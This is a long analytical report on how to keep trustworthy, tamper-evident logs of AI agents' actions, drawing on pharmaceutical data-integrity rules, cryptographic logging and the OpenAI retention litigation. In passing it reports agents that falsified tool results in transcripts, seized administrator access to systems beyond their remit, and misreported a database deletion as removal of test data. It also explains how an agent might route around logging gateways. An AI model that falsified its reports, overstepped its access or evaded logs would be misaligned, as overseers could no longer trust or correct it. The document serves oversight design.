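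| Term | What it requires | A record that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Attributable | The record identifies who or what acted | The log names a service account that the agent shares with six scripts |
| Legible | People can read and understand it for as long as the firm keeps it | The tool call survives in a compressed format, but nobody kept the program that decodes it |
| Contemporaneous | The system makes the record when the event happens | The harness saves its log only when a run ends, and the engineer kills the run at 14:05 |
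| Original | The firm keeps the first capture or a true copy | The company keeps a model's summary of the run and deletes the transcript |
| Accurate | The record matches what happened | The transcript reports the deletion of test data, but the server deleted customer data |
| Complete | Nothing is missing, including failures and repeats | The log omits two earlier commands that the server refused |
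| Consistent | Entries follow a single order and format | The harness uses local time and the server uses UTC, so the deletion seems to come before the request |
| Enduring | The record lasts for the whole retention period | The log is on a temporary disk that the next restart wipes |
| Available | Reviewers can get it when they need it | Only a contractor who has left can open the archive |

The FDA's guidance uses only the original five letters, though it defines data integrity as completeness, consistency and accuracy, which covers part of the longer list. The draft of Chapter 4 goes further. ECA Academy's *EMA* (2025), a first assessment of the draft, notes that it has grown from 9 pages to 17 and applies a list called ALCOA++ to both fixed and interactive data. *Changes and Additions in the New Eudralex vol. 4, Chapter 4* (Elhauge, 2026) explains the ten terms of ALCOA++. The tenth,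 "traceable", means that a reviewer can follow a piece of data through every change back to its source.

These terms describe a good record but don't explain how to tell whether a particular record is good. The tool calls that agents falsified in July were attributable to a run, and the system captured them at the time in their original form. They failed only on accuracy, and nobody could have discovered that from the entries alone unless the forgery was clumsy.

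### A model log entry

Neither the FDA nor the European regulators prescribe a log format for AI agents. The entry below applies their rules to the command that deleted the database. All the values are invented.

| Field | Example | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number | Run 8812, entry 41 | Nobody can see that an entry has gone missing |
| Agent identity | Run 8812, using a credential issued for this run alone | Any other agent with the same credential could have sent the command |
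| Operator identity | The engineer's personal account, with approvals off since 09:12 | Investigators can't tell who started the run or removed the safeguard |
| Checkpoint hash | a41f…07c2 | If the provider changed the weights at noon, later tests may examine the wrong model |
| System prompt version | Version 31, stored in full | Nobody knows whether the agent had instructions to leave production databases alone |
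| Harness version and settings | Build 5.2.1, temperature 0.7 | Engineers can't tell whether this build had a check on destructive commands |
| Full input | The request, the system prompt and seven files, word for word | A misread file looks the same as a file that was wrong |
| Full output | The model's reasoning and reply | Investigators lose their best lead on what the agent took the database to be |
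| Tool call | The exact delete command, the server's address and the account used | The agent's own description of its action is all that remains |
| Raw result | The server's reply, before the harness shortens it | Nobody can tell whether the agent had seen that it deleted the wrong data when it reported success |
| Time | Sent 14:03:07.212 UTC, answered 14:03:07.640, clock checked at 14:00 | Investigators can't match the entry to the server's log |

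The entry number comes from a rule for paper records. The FDA recommends bound notebooks with numbered pages so that a missing page is easy to notice, and suggests that firms issue blank forms in numbered sets and account for every form afterwards. A harness could do the same by giving each run a number before it starts. If the company issued 200 run numbers on Tuesday and has 199 transcripts, it knows one is missing. Numbered entries would also expose a tool call missing from the middle of a transcript, unless someone can renumber them. For that reason, some engineers would also link each entry to the previous one with a hash.

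The full input takes up by far the most space because the harness resends much of the same text to the model at every step. The harness can save space by storing each file once and listing the file's hash in every entry that used it. If someone later edits the file on the company's server, the stored copy still shows what the agent read.

A company that rents a model over the internet can't fill in the checkpoint hash itself, because it never sees the weights. The developer would have to return an identifier with each response, and the company would have to trust that the identifier is correct. Even so, an identifier issued before anyone knew there would be an investigation is better evidence than one supplied afterwards.

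If the company later finds that the harness's clock was two seconds fast, the Part 11 approach is to keep the original entry and add a correction that gives the new time, the reason for the change, and the name of the person who made it. A reviewer who doubted the correction could still use the original time, 14:03:07.

### Originals, metadata and copies

The FDA defines metadata as the information needed to understand a piece of data. Its guidance gives the example of the number 23, which is meaningless without a unit such as "mg". Metadata also includes the time, the user, the instrument and the audit trail, and the firm must keep it attached to the data for the whole retention period. In the database case, a line that reads "1 object deleted" is data, but it is of little use without the server's name and the account that issued the command.

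A copy can replace an original if it preserves the content and meaning, including all the metadata that a reviewer needs to reconstruct the activity. The transcripts OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues would probably have failed this test, because they lacked the times of individual actions. A drug company that gave an inspector a similar copy would have to account for the missing times.

The guidance also distinguishes static records, such as printouts, from dynamic ones, which a reviewer can reprocess. Its example is the file from an infrared spectrometer, an instrument that identifies substances by the light they absorb. A chemist can reprocess the file but not a printout, which may leave out a contaminant if it doesn't show the full spectrum. Likewise, an investigator can sort a structured log by time and match it against a server's records, which would be slow with a PDF of the same log.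 A summary is even less useful because its writer has already decided what to include.

The FDA also expects a laboratory to save data from chromatography, a technique for separating the substances in a sample, after each step instead of at the end of a series. This includes data from aborted runs, which the laboratory must investigate and justify. If OpenAI had copied each transcript entry to outside storage as soon as the agent acted, the container resets in July would have erased the agents' memory but not the record.

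Laboratories must also keep results they have good reason to reject. If a firm rejects a failed test because the equipment was faulty, the failed result stays in the batch record beside the explanation. The FDA forbids "testing into compliance", in which a firm tests one sample after another until one passes. An AI developer could do something similar by repeating a safety evaluation and reporting only the best run. Requiring a record of every run would make that harder to hide.

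### Who controls the log and who reads it

Someone who can both write a record and change the settings of the system that stores it can remove the traces of a false entry. The FDA therefore recommends that a system's administrators be independent of the people responsible for the content of its records. Alstrup (2024), a Danish medicines inspector, quotes a similar principle from laboratory rules, that people with an interest in the data must not be able to switch off the audit trail. In the slides, Alstrup shows a paper batch record beside electronic versions and asks why an inspector should accept the electronic one. Part of the answer is that the staff who made the record cannot rewrite it without being detected.

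With AI, the agent itself has to count as a party with an interest in the data. In the database case, neither the agent nor the engineer who switched off approvals should be able to edit the harness's logs. The July breach offers some evidence that this separation works, since the outside researchers found no case of an agent changing the transcripts that a separate mechanism had stored.

Separation can also fail. Part 11 distinguishes closed systems, where the people responsible for the records control access, from open systems, where they don't. Open systems need extra protection, such as encryption and digital signatures. OpenAI would presumably have called Artifactory a closed system in April. By July 13, agents had administrator credentials for it, so it was no longer closed. A developer that tests agents' ability to break into software should probably treat any system those agents can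 reach as open from the start.

An audit trail does little good if nobody reviews it. The FDA compares this review to checking the crossings-out on a paper record, and it wants the people who review the data to review the trail at the same time. If a regulation requires a firm to review data before releasing a batch, the firm needs to review the trail by then too. The FDA also requires a full formal investigation of any suspected falsification, however the firm learned of it. An AI developer adopting these rules would have to decide in advance who reviews its agents' logs, how often, and who must be told about anything suspicious.

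### Where the analogy is weak

A drug manufacturer makes the same product many times by a written procedure. The master production record sets out each step and the batch record shows whether staff followed it, so a reviewer can compare the two. The manufacturer can also calculate a theoretical yield, the amount of product that the ingredients should produce. If they should make 100,000 tablets and the firm has only 91,000, the record should explain the shortfall. Under § 211.192, a yield outside the set limits counts as a discrepancy, so an unexpected yield may reveal a gap in the records.

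An agent's run has no theoretical yield, because nobody knows beforehand how many files an agent should open to clear out test data. Neither twelve nor sixty would look wrong. The closest substitute is a list of what the agent must not do. In the database case, the engineer asked the agent to remove test data, so a command aimed at any other data would count as a discrepancy. Investigators can also compare the agent's log with the server's. These checks catch actions that break a limit or reach another system, but an agent that stays within its permissions while working towards the wrong goal might pass both.

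The drug rules require a second person to review laboratory records, but there is too much text here for anyone to apply that rule literally. Even if the 1,196 transcripts in the larger set from OpenAI averaged only one million tokens each, they would total roughly 900 million words. One person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 30 years to finish. An AI reviewer could do most of the reading, but it can also miss things, and a developer would need to keep records of its work as well.

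A drug company can hold a batch in its warehouse until the quality unit has reviewed the record, but an AI agent's command takes effect within a second. To get the same protection, an AI company would have to require approval before the agent acts, which is practical for commands that delete databases but hardly for every command.

The drug rules also rely on deterrence. To deter falsification, Part 11 requires written policies that hold individuals accountable for what they do under their electronic signatures. A technician who forges a result may lose their career. Developers can train an agent not to forge results, but they can't deter it with the threat of dismissal, so investigators have to rely more on records from systems the agent can't alter. Developers can deter their own staff in the usual way, although people in the drug industry have broken these rules often enough to show that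 deterrence has limits.

Drug regulators have so far been unwilling to extend their framework to the kind of AI at issue here. The draft of PIC/S's *Annex 22* covers only models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input. It bars large language models from "critical" uses, meaning those that directly affect patients, product quality or data integrity. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, argues that the draft's approval process could not work for language models anyway. Firms would have to prove that the test data was independent of the training data, but outsiders don't know what a language model was trained on. A language model's explanations may also be rationalisations after the fact, and its probabilities do not measure whether a statement is true.

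The ban may not last. According to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*, the EMA is reassessing it after respondents to the consultation supported such models, and is considering guardrails and risk-based controls. The EMA planned a two-day meeting for June 30 and July 1 to gather expert evidence (*Good manufacturing practice multistakeholder workshop*, 2026).

Drapeau's objections concern how to establish beforehand that a model is fit for a task, so they apply much less to rules on what to record. Under Annex 22, firms would document any change to a model or the system around it and decide whether the change calls for new tests. They would also have measures to detect unauthorised changes, and would record which test data they used, when, and how many times. A developer could do all of this for a language model, where the need is, if anything, greater. If a model always gives the same output for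 the same input, investigators can recover a lost output by running the model again, but a language model may answer differently the second time.

### Grading the rules by risk

The usual reply to the problem of volume is that the rules need not apply equally to everything. The FDA says its regulations allow "flexible and risk-based strategies". Where the regulations set no schedule for reviewing an audit trail, the firm sets one based on how critical the data is, what controls protect it and how it could affect the product. For example, logs of an instrument's operating status may need less frequent review than changes to test results.

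An AI regulator could work in a similar way. A basic log and an occasional spot check might be enough for an agent that only answers questions about a public website. The agent with access to the customer database would need the full entry set out above, and someone would review every destructive command. The strictest rules would apply to tests in which a developer encourages an unreleased model to attack software.

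Drug regulators allow more flexibility in reviewing records than in keeping them. The FDA lets a firm review some audit trails less often, but it still expects the laboratory to keep all its data, including obvious errors. Europe's 2011 rules let a risk assessment influence whether a system had an audit trail at all, but the proposed revision largely removes that choice. Being stricter about keeping records makes sense because a firm that has reviewed too little can go back to them after an incident, but only if they exist. The drawback is that the firm ends up holding a great deal of material, much of it about its users.

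Any grading also depends on someone judging the risk correctly. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* describes a European drug company that used an AI tool to rate the risk of departures from its procedures. Quality staff approved each rating, and each looked reasonable. When the company compared several months of ratings by site, it found that one site had never received a "high". The tool had learned from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. The tool looked for words such as "sterile" and, when it didn't find them, rated some serious events as low or medium.

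OpenAI could easily have made a similar mistake with Artifactory. A server that supplies software packages would look minor in most risk assessments, well below the models and the test results, but it mattered because of what agents did with it. It would be safer to grade a system by what agents could do if they misused it than by its intended purpose.

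## The case for logs that reveal any alteration

Under the drug rules, the firm keeps its own records. An inspector who reads an audit trail has to trust that the firm's administrators have not altered it, or hope that any alteration was careless enough to notice. Since about 1990, cryptographers have developed ways to keep a log that an outsider can check without trusting its keeper. A log is tamper-evident if an outsider can detect any later alteration, even if nobody could have prevented it. In an AI incident, the log might be altered by an employee hiding a mistake, an intruder who has taken over the log server, or the AI agent whose actions it records.

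*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) begins with the example of a laboratory notebook. An inventor makes dated entries in a bound book, and a notary occasionally stamps it. The notebook is good evidence because paper shows signs of tampering and an outsider has seen it. A digital file offers neither protection, since someone can change it without leaving a mark on the disk. Haber and Stornetta wanted to get both protections from the data alone.

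### Chaining the entries

In the database case, entry 41 of run 8812 records the delete command. To chain the log, the harness stores the previous entry's hash in each new entry, then hashes the result. In symbols, h₄₁ = H(h₄₀ ‖ e₄₁), where H is the hash function, e₄₁ is the text of entry 41, and ‖ joins the two pieces end to end. The hash of entry 41 therefore depends on every earlier entry.

Suppose an engineer later edits entry 41 so that the command appears to target test data. The hashes in this table are invented and cut to four characters. A real hash from SHA-256, a common hash function, has 64 characters.

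| Entry | What it records | Hash when written | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | The agent reads the file containing the password | 7d20 | 7d20 |
| 41 | The delete command | 5b7a | e203 |
| 42 | The agent reports that the test data is gone | c914 | 18fe |
| 43 | The run ends | 06bd | a75c |

If the engineer changes only entry 41, its hash becomes e203, but entry 42 still contains 5b7a. The engineer can correct entry 42, but then its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 43. To hide a single edit, the engineer would have to recompute every later link. The same is true of deleting an entry or swapping two of them.

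The hash function in a hash-chained log is public, so someone who controls the whole log can alter an entry and recompute all the hashes in less than a second, leaving no broken links. They can also delete entries from the end, because the shortened chain is still valid.

*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes a way to stop intruders from altering earlier log entries undetected. The logging machine starts with a secret key, and a trusted machine elsewhere holds a copy. For each entry, the logging machine uses the current key to compute an authentication tag, hashes that key to get the next one, and erases the old key. Nobody can run a hash function backwards, so an intruder who arrives after entry 43 finds only the key for entry 44 and can't compute a valid tag for an altered entry 41. The intruder can still delete entries, but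 the trusted machine will discover this when it next receives the log. A properly finished log also has a special closing entry, so a missing end is obvious.

This scheme offers little protection against the company itself. Whoever controls the trusted machine has the first key and can derive all the others, so if the company owns both machines, an outside investigator still has to trust that the company hasn't altered the logs.

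### Fingerprints held by a witness

The company can remove this need for trust by giving its latest hash to an outside witness. Suppose it sends 06bd at 14:10, and the witness stores the value with its arrival time. In October, an investigator recomputes the chain from the company's copy of the log. The result is 06bd if nobody has altered the log, and a75c if the engineer has rewritten it. The engineer can't change the witness's copy of the hash to match.

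That one value covers all 43 entries but reveals nothing about the prompt or the customers. Haber and Stornetta considered sending whole documents to a third party, but objected that this would expose the contents and take a lot of storage, two problems that a hash avoids.

The company can still rewrite anything it has logged since it last submitted a hash. If it submits one on the hour, an engineer who wants to hide the 14:03 deletion has 57 minutes to do so. Schneier and Kelsey treat the interval as depending on how often the designers expect someone to take over the machine. An agent that can attack software might do so at any moment, so a developer testing one should submit hashes every few seconds. For an ordinary coding agent, a hash every few minutes and one before each destructive command might be enough.

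A witness could also lie for a client. Haber and Stornetta proposed that a time-stamping service link all its clients' hashes into a single chain, so that each client's certificate contains part of the previous client's. Anyone who doubts a certificate can check it against the neighbouring clients' certificates. The service could cheat only by preparing a fake chain longer than the most suspicious challenger would check.

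Their other proposal needs no central service. The document's hash selects k witnesses from a large pool, and all of them sign it. To get a false date, a forger would have to keep altering the document until its hash selected only accomplices. If a fraction ε of the pool is corrupt, this takes about ε⁻ᵏ attempts. With half the pool corrupt and 80 witnesses, the forger would need about 10²⁴ attempts. If nine in ten were corrupt, the same protection would take about 530 witnesses, which is far too many for every log entry but might be manageable for one hash a day.

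Publishing hashes is simpler. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, suggested printing a daily hash in a newspaper advertisement. Libraries in many places would then keep the newspaper on microfilm. Firms can also witness each other's logs. Schneier and Kelsey describe a variation in which machines record each other's latest hashes in their own logs. If the company and its hosting firm did this every few minutes, neither could rewrite its older entries unnoticed without the other's help.

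A witness can prove that a log has changed but can't restore it. If someone wipes the log, the value 06bd shows that something is missing, but nobody can work out the delete command from it. Schneier and Kelsey point out that no cryptographic method can prevent deletion. To prevent it, a company needs storage that accepts new data but doesn't let anyone change or erase what is already there. Their examples are recordable CDs and paper printouts, and they mention that Cliff Stoll attached a printer to a network computer for this purpose. Some cloud services now offer a software version that blocks deletion of a file before a set date. To be able to prove what happened, a company needs both a witness and this kind of storage.

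The protection also depends on the hash function, which may not stay secure for as long as the company has to keep the records. If someone finds a way to make two different files with the same hash, every hash from that function comes into doubt. Haber and Stornetta proposed renewing old certificates by stamping them with a newer function before the old one breaks. A year later, with Bayer, they corrected this proposal. The company has to stamp the document and the certificate together, because if it stamps only the certificate, a forger could produce a second document that matches it. The company must therefore still have the original log when it renews.

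### Eight entries in a tree

Adding an entry to a hash chain is easy, but proving that an entry belongs to the chain can take a lot of data, because the company has to supply a hash for every later entry. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) estimated that such a proof might take 800 MB for a random event in a log of 80 million events, compared with 3 KB in the paper's own system.

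They used a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one hash covers the whole log. Suppose a log contains only entries 36 to 43. In the diagram, each label stands for a hash, and its numbers show which entries that hash covers.

```
                    36–43 (root)
                  /              \
             36–39                40–43
            /     \              /     \
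        36–37     38–39      40–41     42–43
        /  \      /  \       /  \      /  \
      36    37  38    39   40    41  42    43
```

The bottom row contains the hash of each entry. The company joins hashes 40 and 41 and hashes the result to get 40–41. It does the same at every level up to the root, which it sends to the witness.

An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the tree. To prove that the delete command is there, the company gives the investigator entry 41 and three hashes: 40, 42–43 and 36–39. The investigator then takes four steps:

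1. Hash entry 41.
2. Join the result to hash 40 and hash them together, which gives 40–41.
3. Join that to 42–43, which gives 40–43.
4. Join 36–39 to that, which gives the root.

If the root matches the witness's copy, the entry is the one the company originally logged. If anyone has changed even one character of the command, step 1 and every later step give a different hash. The investigator never sees the other seven entries. A reader could still identify a short, predictable entry by hashing guesses until one matched hash 40, so the harness should add a random number to each entry before hashing it.

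A consistency proof shows that the company has only added to the log. Suppose the witness received one root after entry 41 and another after entry 43. The first tree had six entries, so its root was the hash of 36–39 and 40–41. The company supplies the hashes of 36–39, 40–41 and 42–43. The investigator joins the first two and checks that the result is the old root. The investigator then joins 40–41 to 42–43, joins 36–39 to the result, and checks that this gives the new root. Since the same two hashes account for entries 36 to 41 in both trees, those entries have not changed.

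Each extra level of the tree doubles the number of entries but adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. A log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries has 20 levels above the bottom row, so an inclusion proof needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. The same proof from a hash chain would take about 17 MB on average. A consistency proof for a log of this size needs at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle to using logs that reveal any alteration. Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, which would have been enough to record one action a second from each of the roughly 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board.

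### Who checks the log

The best-known use of these trees is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that browsers use to confirm which website they have reached. A website's owner can search the logs for certificates they never requested, though the logs don't stop anyone from issuing a bad certificate. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling set out the current version in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (December 2021), written for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. They label it experimental, though it draws on experience with a version already in use. They also note that the same mechanism could log any kind of data.

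When one of these logs accepts an entry, it returns a signed timestamp. Anyone holding the timestamp can later request an inclusion proof, which shows that the entry is in the log. If the log can't produce one, the timestamp is evidence of misconduct. An AI company's harness could collect a timestamp for each tool call. If an entry later disappeared, anyone with a copy of its timestamp could show that the log had accepted it.

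Website owners have a reason to watch the certificate logs, but an AI company's private log may have no readers until something goes wrong. Crosby and Wallach stress that "tamper-evidence requires auditing". If the keeper of a log knows nobody will check a new entry, it can change that entry without being caught. They therefore assume at least one honest auditor who regularly demands proofs. For AI logs, the auditor could be a regulator, an insurer or a customer, but someone would have to take on the job before an incident.

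A dishonest keeper might also maintain two logs. The company could show its insurer a log in which the engineer had switched approvals off, and show an investigator another in which approvals were on. Both logs would have valid trees, and both readers would receive correct proofs. The readers could discover that they had seen different logs only by comparing roots. Laurie and colleagues leave this comparison outside their design and accept that users must trust each log to some extent. Crosby and Wallach instead have clients immediately pass every root they receive to auditors, who compare them. Publishing each root in one place that everyone can see would also work.

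### Signed weights and hardware attestation

The model log entry includes the checkpoint's hash, but that is useful only if someone can tell which model it belongs to. A developer can make this possible by signing its weights. It hashes the weight files, adds the model's name and version, and signs all of this with its secret key. Anyone with the files can then confirm that they are the ones the developer released. If the developer converts the weights to a less precise number format to make the model run faster, the hash changes, and the new version needs its own signature.

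Lodging this statement with an outsider before any incident prevents the developer from naming a different checkpoint afterwards. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, describes a service that could act as the outsider. The design, known as SCITT, became a proposed IETF standard in June 2026. A firm signs a statement about a piece of software, and the service checks the statement against the service's policy, adds it to a log and returns a receipt. Birkholz and colleagues compare the service to a notary. Anyone can check the receipt later without contacting the service, and the firm may encrypt the statement. Their examples concern ordinary software, but a file of model weights would fit the design equally well.

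A signature on the weights shows who released them but not whether they were running at a given time. A provider could report the hash of an approved checkpoint and run a different one. Hardware attestation is meant to detect this substitution. A protected part of the processor hashes the software that the machine loads and signs the result with a key that never leaves the chip. If the hashes cover the weights and the harness, a company that rents a model could confirm which checkpoint it is using without seeing the weights.

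No settled standard does this for large models. The IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, the SCITT group's document list, includes two proposals. One, a draft from November 2026, would link published hashes of model weights to attested machines. The other, from October, would add claims about the model, software and hardware to an agent's action records. Both are first versions that the group has not adopted.

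Attestation also has a weakness that hash trees lack. Crosby and Wallach observe that trusted hardware has to withstand an attacker with complete physical access to it, whereas their own scheme requires only that the keeper of the log answer challenges correctly. An AI developer or its cloud provider has that access to its own servers. A large model also runs on many chips, all of which would need attestation. And measurements taken when a machine starts won't reveal that an agent broke into it later.

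### Standards for agent logs

ISO/IEC 24970 is the closest thing to an official standard for AI logs. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, a listing of the final draft, gives its scope as common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events, for use with a risk management system. The scope doesn't mention detecting alterations. According to VDE, a German engineering association, a draft European standard meant to support the EU's AI Act refers to ISO/IEC 24970. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a catalogue entry for the European version, lists a publication date of June 2027.

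Work at the IETF focuses more on tamper evidence but is much less settled. In late November 2026, the SCITT group's list had 39 related drafts by outside contributors, about half of them concerning AI agents or models. One was only a notice that its author had abandoned the proposal. Anyone can submit such a draft, and it expires after six months.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), one of the more detailed proposals, requires each record to identify the agent, the session, the action and its outcome, and to contain the SHA-256 hash of the previous record. The August revision adds a field showing whether the system wrote the record before, during or after the action. The proposal requires systems that count as high-risk under the AI Act to write a record before any action that changes something outside the agent, such as a database. Sharif's reason is that a log written afterwards can't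 show that anyone checked the action before it happened.

Sharif's format would leave gaps in the database case. The field for the model is optional, and it contains a name such as "gpt-4o-2025-03-01" instead of a hash of the weights. To protect privacy, records contain hashes of the agent's input and output instead of the text. An investigator could verify a copy of the prompt only if the company had kept one elsewhere. Signatures and outside timestamps are also optional, so a company could fill in every mandatory field and still be able to recompute the whole chain.

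In the draft *AGTP-LOG* (Hood, 2026), the platform that manages the agents signs the log entries, and the agents have no access to its key. Hood concludes that an agent cannot forge, alter or omit its own records, and calls this a structural property that needs no enforcement. That seems too confident, because by July 19 OpenAI's agents controlled the cluster of machines that Artifactory ran on, and they could have reached a signing key stored there. The log entries record an agent's creation, changes of status and revocation, so they also would not show which command deleted the database.

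### False entries and missing ones

*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a signed format for an agent's messages and tool calls. A signature shows that whoever holds the key signed the record, and a hash tree shows that nobody has changed it since. Cryptography can't provide the "cryptographic proof that recorded = actual behavior" promised in the slides that introduced the format at an IETF meeting. A signed record would still have contained the false tool results that METR and Redwood Research found in OpenAI's July transcripts.

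Schneier and Kelsey wrote that once an attacker controls a machine, it will log whatever the attacker wants. Crosby and Wallach accepted that a malicious client could insert garbage, and promised only that nobody could hide or change an entry undetected once a client had correctly added it.

That promise is valuable because most people who falsify records do so after learning that the records matter. Haber and Stornetta describe a company that stamps all its documents on the day it creates them. By the time the company learns which ones are incriminating, it is too late to change them undetected. An engineer who finds out at 14:20 that the customer database is gone would also be too late to change the earlier log entries. But an agent that is cheating on a test can identify what to hide while it is acting, so it can falsify the entry from the start.

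A witness's timestamp has a similar limitation. If the witness receives a root at 14:10, that shows entry 41 existed by then, but not that the agent sent the command at 14:03:07. Bayer and colleagues explain how to establish the earliest time an entry could have been written, by including something in the log that nobody could have known before then. The witness could issue a new random number every minute, and the harness could copy each one into the log. If the harness also submitted a root every minute, investigators could place each entry within a minute or two, even if the harness's clock was wrong. By comparison, some of the estimated times in the July transcripts could be off by hours.

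An agent is less able to falsify a log entry if it can't reach the software that writes it. The company could route every tool call through a separate gateway that records the command, waits for the log to confirm the entry, and then sends the command on. The gateway would also record the server's reply before passing it to the agent's machine. Sharif allows for this arrangement and requires each record to name the component that wrote it if the agent didn't. But a gateway can log only what passes through it, and the agents in July found a route that nobody had meant them to use.

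Entry numbers reveal a missing command only if it passed through the gateway. A command that bypassed the gateway never got a number, so the log would run from 40 to 41 without a gap. To expose such commands, the server could also number its replies to each credential. If its reply to the delete command is numbered five but the company's log contains only four commands under that credential, one is missing from the log.

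That is a simple case of matching one party's log against another's. To hide the deletion in the database case, someone would have to falsify both the agent's transcript and the hosting firm's log before either firm's next hash reached a witness. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) would extend the idea to tasks that pass through several agents and services. Its design spreads the creation of audit records among them and passes shared context along with the task, so that a reader can connect what the user wanted with who authorised each step and what was done.

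The hosting firm's log can't be used to check the agent's reasoning or the files it read beforehand, because neither reaches the database server. If the company rents its model, the provider receives the prompt and generates the reasoning, so it could keep hashes of both for comparison. When a developer tests its own model on its own machines, as OpenAI did in July, no outsider receives the prompt or the reasoning.

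## The case for keeping fewer records for less time

A model provider's hash is useful only if someone still has the text to compare with it. But people and firms often type that text in confidence and expect the provider to delete it. Those who favour short retention argue that almost none of it will ever be relevant to an incident, while all of it is exposed to theft and court orders for as long as a company holds it.

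### Whose secrets the logs contain

OpenAI has made much of this case in court filings against The New York Times, which is suing it for copyright infringement. In a June 2025 objection, OpenAI (2025) pointed out that people use ChatGPT to write wedding vows, plan household budgets and learn about a relative's illness. It argued that they write openly because they know they can delete the conversation. This is probably true of many people, though OpenAI has a commercial interest in the argument and supported it with a sworn declaration rather than a study of users.

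Chats can still be sensitive after names are removed. In a filing that December, OpenAI (2025) explained that its anonymization process removes names, contact details and identifying numbers but leaves the substance, such as a trading strategy or a journalist's notes on an investigation. Users may also object to who reads their chats. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action alleging that staff at outside companies review conversations without users' consent.

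In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a firm keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as its purpose requires, and people can ask the firm to erase it. There are exceptions, including one for legal claims. A developer that wanted to keep chats for investigating incidents would have to name that purpose and justify how long it kept them, and could not keep them just because they might be useful one day.

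Business customers have their own secrets. In the database case, the transcript would include the company's files and the password to its database server. Many customers have also made promises to other people about their data. For example, a legal research service that sends its clients' questions to OpenAI's models relies on OpenAI's deletion policy when it tells those clients how long their questions will be kept.

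Chains of thought can expose both customers and the developer, because a model often restates a customer's confidential material while reasoning, and a rival could use a large collection of raw reasoning to train a competing model. Ezell and colleagues note that public incident databases usually lack chains of thought because reporting is voluntary and the material is sensitive. This is mainly a reason not to show the reasoning to outsiders, since a developer can store it without publishing it. But a thief who got into the store would have all of it in one place, along with any passwords the agents had handled.

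The burden of keeping records depends on the kind of record. At a million tokens each, the 1,196 transcripts in OpenAI's larger set would take up about five gigabytes, little enough to fit on a phone. Customers' chats are a much bigger burden. OpenAI told the court that it held tens of billions of them and that keeping the deleted ones too would take months of engineering work. (The public version of the filing redacts the exact figures.) The chats are also hard to search, because OpenAI compresses them for long-term storage and only a little metadata, such as the date, stays searchable. To find every chat that mentions a particular company, OpenAI would have to decompress them all.

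### What OpenAI keeps

OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) lists how long the company keeps customers' text when it has no legal duty to keep it longer.

| Service | What happens to the text |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | OpenAI keeps a chat until the user deletes it, then erases it within 30 days |
| ChatGPT Team | Each user decides what to keep, and OpenAI erases deleted or unsaved chats within 30 days |
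| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | The customer's administrators set the period, and OpenAI erases deleted chats within 30 days |
| API, through which other firms' software uses the models | OpenAI removes inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days |
| API with zero data retention | OpenAI never logs inputs or outputs |

So OpenAI may hold an ordinary chat for longer than the 30 days, and a user who never deletes anything may have years of conversations on its servers.

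If the company in the database case rented its model through the standard API, the provider would keep the prompt and reasoning for a month. Under a zero-retention agreement, it would keep neither. The company's own log would then be the only record of what the agent read and thought, so nobody could check it against another.

### The order to keep deleted chats

The Times and other news publishers allege that ChatGPT infringes their copyright partly by reproducing their articles for users, so they want to see what it wrote. In January 2025, they asked the court to stop OpenAI from deleting chats. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused, but asked whether OpenAI could set deleted chats aside or make them anonymous. By May, OpenAI had not said whether it would do either without a court order.

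On May 13, Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be ...", even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it. In a letter dated the next day, OpenAI (2025) protested that it would have to disregard legal and contractual commitments to hundreds of millions of people, businesses and governments.

In a second *Order* (2025), Wang declined to change the first. The judge imagined a user who gets around the Times's paywall with ChatGPT, hears about the lawsuit and deletes the chats. If many users did this, the chats OpenAI still had would understate the copying, and a sample of them would be misleading. Investigators of AI incidents have the same problem, because someone who has used an agent to attack a company has more reason than most users to delete the conversation.

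OpenAI replied in its June objection that the publishers had no evidence of such users and that, by the publishers' own estimate, at least 99.994% of the chats would have nothing to do with their claims. It added that the theory made no sense for API customers, who cannot pick out particular logs for deletion. OpenAI seems right about the API. For ChatGPT, neither side had yet compared deleted chats with kept ones, although Wang had told them to pursue a way of doing so. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's challenge on June 26. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), Stein called it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they had infringed copyright.

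The order stopped individuals and smaller firms from permanently deleting their chats, but many of the largest customers still could. Wang excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, and customers with zero-retention agreements had nothing on OpenAI's servers to preserve. Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) reports that Wang assured users the data would not become public and that the order was "not forever".

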